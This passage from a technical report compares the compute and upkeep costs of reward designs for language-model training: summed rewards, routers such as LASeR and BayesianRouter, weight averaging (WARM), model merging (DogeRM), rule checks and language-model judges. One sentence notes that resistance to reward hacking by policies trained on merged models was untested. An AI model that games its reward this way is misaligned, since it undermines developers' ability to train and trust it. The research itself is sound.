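Nguyen and colleagues timed LASeR on GSM8K with the policy and four reward models from their main experiments. On the same hardware, averaging all four scores took about twice as long as LASeR, and taking the models in turn took about three times as long.

LASeR's twofold speed-up over the averaged ensemble comes mostly from scoring with one model instead of four, since both trained for ten rounds. By the formula above, this means s was about half of G, a much larger share than in the 70-billion-parameter example. Loading the models probably accounts for part of that share. LASeR's threefold speed-up over taking the models in turn comes mostly from faster convergence. Taking turns also uses one model at a time, but it needed 25 rounds to converge, which alone explains a factor of 2.5. A single fixed reward model also needed only ten rounds,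 and it requires no router.

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* reports a timing test of BayesianRouter, also on GSM8K, with eight reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. BayesianRouter was slower than the smallest model alone, but much faster than the largest alone or a majority vote of all eight. LASeR was slightly faster than BayesianRouter because it reuses the policy's own representation of the prompts, while BayesianRouter runs a separate encoder over each pair of responses.

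In this test, holding the eight reward models in memory took seven of the eight GPUs and left one for training the policy, while runs with a single reward model could spread policy training over several. The largest model has nearly half of the pool's parameters, so much of the compute saved over a majority vote must come from calling it less often. BayesianRouter's choice of model doesn't depend on how much compute the model uses, and a router that usually chose the largest one would lose much of this saving. Wu and Lu leave routing by both accuracy and compute to future work.

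Choosing a reward model for each pair can also add scoring passes. BayesianRouter's four pairs per prompt can take eight passes if they go to different models, while a single model could rank all six responses in six passes.

### Making several rewards cheap

Developers can avoid most of the extra scoring without a router. The table compares the options for four rewards.

| Design | Passes per response | Reward models in memory | Scores available for each response |
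|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, summed | 4 | 4 | All four |
| Four models, one chosen per prompt | 1 | 4 | One |
| One model with four output heads | 1 | 1 | All four |
| Four models averaged into one | 1 | 1 | One combined score |

ArmoRM, a model with several heads, produces all 19 of its scores in one pass over a response. With such a model, 8,192 passes supply every score for the example step, and a weighted sum takes no more compute than routing. Li and colleagues mention a related design, ODIN, which has separate heads for length and quality and trains the policy only on the quality score. However, heads on a shared network may share its mistakes.

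When several reward models estimate the same quality, a developer can average their parameters instead of their scores. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned M reward models from one pre-trained model, varying the data order and training settings, and averaged their parameters φᵢ into a single set φ̄. If the models are close together, each score is approximately

$$r_{\phi_i}(x,y) \approx r_{\bar\phi}(x,y) + \nabla_\phi r_{\bar\phi}(x,y)^\top(\phi_i - \bar\phi)$$

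An ensemble of M reward models needs memory and scoring compute in proportion to M, whereas a single model with their averaged weights φ̄ needs only as much as one reward model. The averaged model's score is close to the average of the M scores because the differences φᵢ − φ̄ between each model's weights and the average add up to zero. Averaging the weights works because the models share their pre-training, and it fails for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random starting point.

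On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. A prompted language model judged these comparisons, and the same method had produced the reward models' training labels, so the test could miss errors shared by the judge and the labels. The M fine-tuning runs also take extra compute, although developers often do several anyway to find good settings. All the reward models in *WARM* learned from the same preferences. Averaging a helpfulness model with a safety model might approximate a weighted sum, but the developer would lose the separate scores needed for a gate or safety threshold.

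Merging can also replace some of the labelled data. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a general reward model with a language model fine-tuned for maths or coding, giving the specialist a weight of 0.35 and keeping the reward model's output layer. Adding a maths model raised accuracy on RewardBench's maths comparisons from 68.2% to 85.2%. When the merged model picked the best of 16 answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. Adding a coding model improved accuracy on coding comparisons, but the merged model did not pick better programs. Merging required no new preference data for training, only a small labelled set for choosing the weight, but the two models must share an architecture. Lin and colleagues did not train a policy with the merged models, so it is unclear how well these would resist reward hacking.

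### Rules and language-model judges

Rule-based checks often take almost no time. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) estimates that a simple reward function runs in microseconds, while a GPT-4 call takes 1 to 10 seconds. Running programs takes longer than simple checks. Li and colleagues allowed up to 10 seconds for each small test and 30 seconds for a larger one. If all 8,192 responses in the example were programs that each reached a 10-second limit once, and 64 could run at a time, testing them would take about 21 minutes. Someone also has to prepare the tests. For their coding experiments, Li and colleagues added a large test to every problem and kept only problems whose reference solution passed all the tests and ran long enough for its speed to be measured.

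Language-model judges usually need more compute than any other kind of reward. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs without a judge and 11.7 hours on five GPUs with a judge, an increase of 33% in time and 66% in GPU hours. *SeekJudge* (2026), which uses a judge to train agents that operate computers, reports that most of its training overhead comes from waiting for judgements, and tests a version that overlaps judging with generation.

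Sorting prompts by category saves the most judge calls. If only a fifth of the prompts need a judge, the example step makes about 1,640 calls instead of 8,192. CGPO does this by applying each judge only to the categories it suits.

### Tuning, labels and upkeep

Repeating a training run takes far more time than routing saves within each step. In the 70-billion-parameter example, one run with four summed reward models takes 80 seconds per step, while two runs with routing take a combined 121 seconds. Summing is therefore faster overall if it avoids even one repeat run.

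A weighted sum may require many training runs, because good weights are hard to find. Four rewards have three independent ratios between their weights, and trying every combination of five values for each ratio would take 125 runs. Testing the weights on a smaller model or in shorter runs would use less compute, but both can give misleading results, as Li and colleagues' maths experiments showed.

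Trust-anchored gating replaces the search for weights with a short probe run for each reward. Each probe lasts 300 steps with a batch of 32, compared with 500 steps and a batch of 256 for the main run, so it uses 7.5% as many samples. Probing two rewards therefore adds 15% to the main run's sample count, and probing four adds 30%.

Categorised training also needs tuning, because developers have to set each category's share of the batch and sometimes its own KL limit. With a pool of general-purpose reward models, they must also decide which to use. Nguyen and colleagues point out that choosing a subset by hand is laborious. Four models have 15 possible subsets and eight have 255, and a bandit algorithm removes the need to test each one.

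BayesianRouter's offline router has to be trained before the run starts, and scoring its 50,402 labelled pairs with four reward models takes about 403,000 passes. Routing saves 24,576 passes per step in the example, so it would make up for these in about 17 steps. The labels cost more than the scoring, unless public preference data cover the right kinds of prompt. Each new reward model also has to score the labelled pairs before the router can learn when to use it.

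Reward models also need updating, because the policy's responses drift away from their training data. Ramé and colleagues note that fresh labels help but require continuous annotation and compute. Five category-specific models may need five sets of labels, some of them from specialists. But replacing one of these models affects only its own category, while replacing one model in a weighted sum can upset the balance between terms on every prompt. Someone also has to define the categories, decide where new kinds of prompt belong and check for misclassified prompts.

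### When each design is cheaper

A weighted sum is more efficient overall than routing prompts by category when the extra rewards take little compute, as with quick rules or several heads on one network. Routing then saves almost no time, and the developer still has to maintain the categories. The same applies to long responses, provided there is enough memory for all the reward models and finding the weights doesn't take several runs.

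Routing costs less than a weighted sum when the rewards come from several large models or slow judges and the responses are short. The case for routing is strongest if the dataset already gives each prompt's category, because the developer doesn't have to train a router. A learned router makes more sense if the developer will reuse it over many runs and the reward models differ widely in size. If one small reward model is good enough for every prompt, using it alone costs less than either design.
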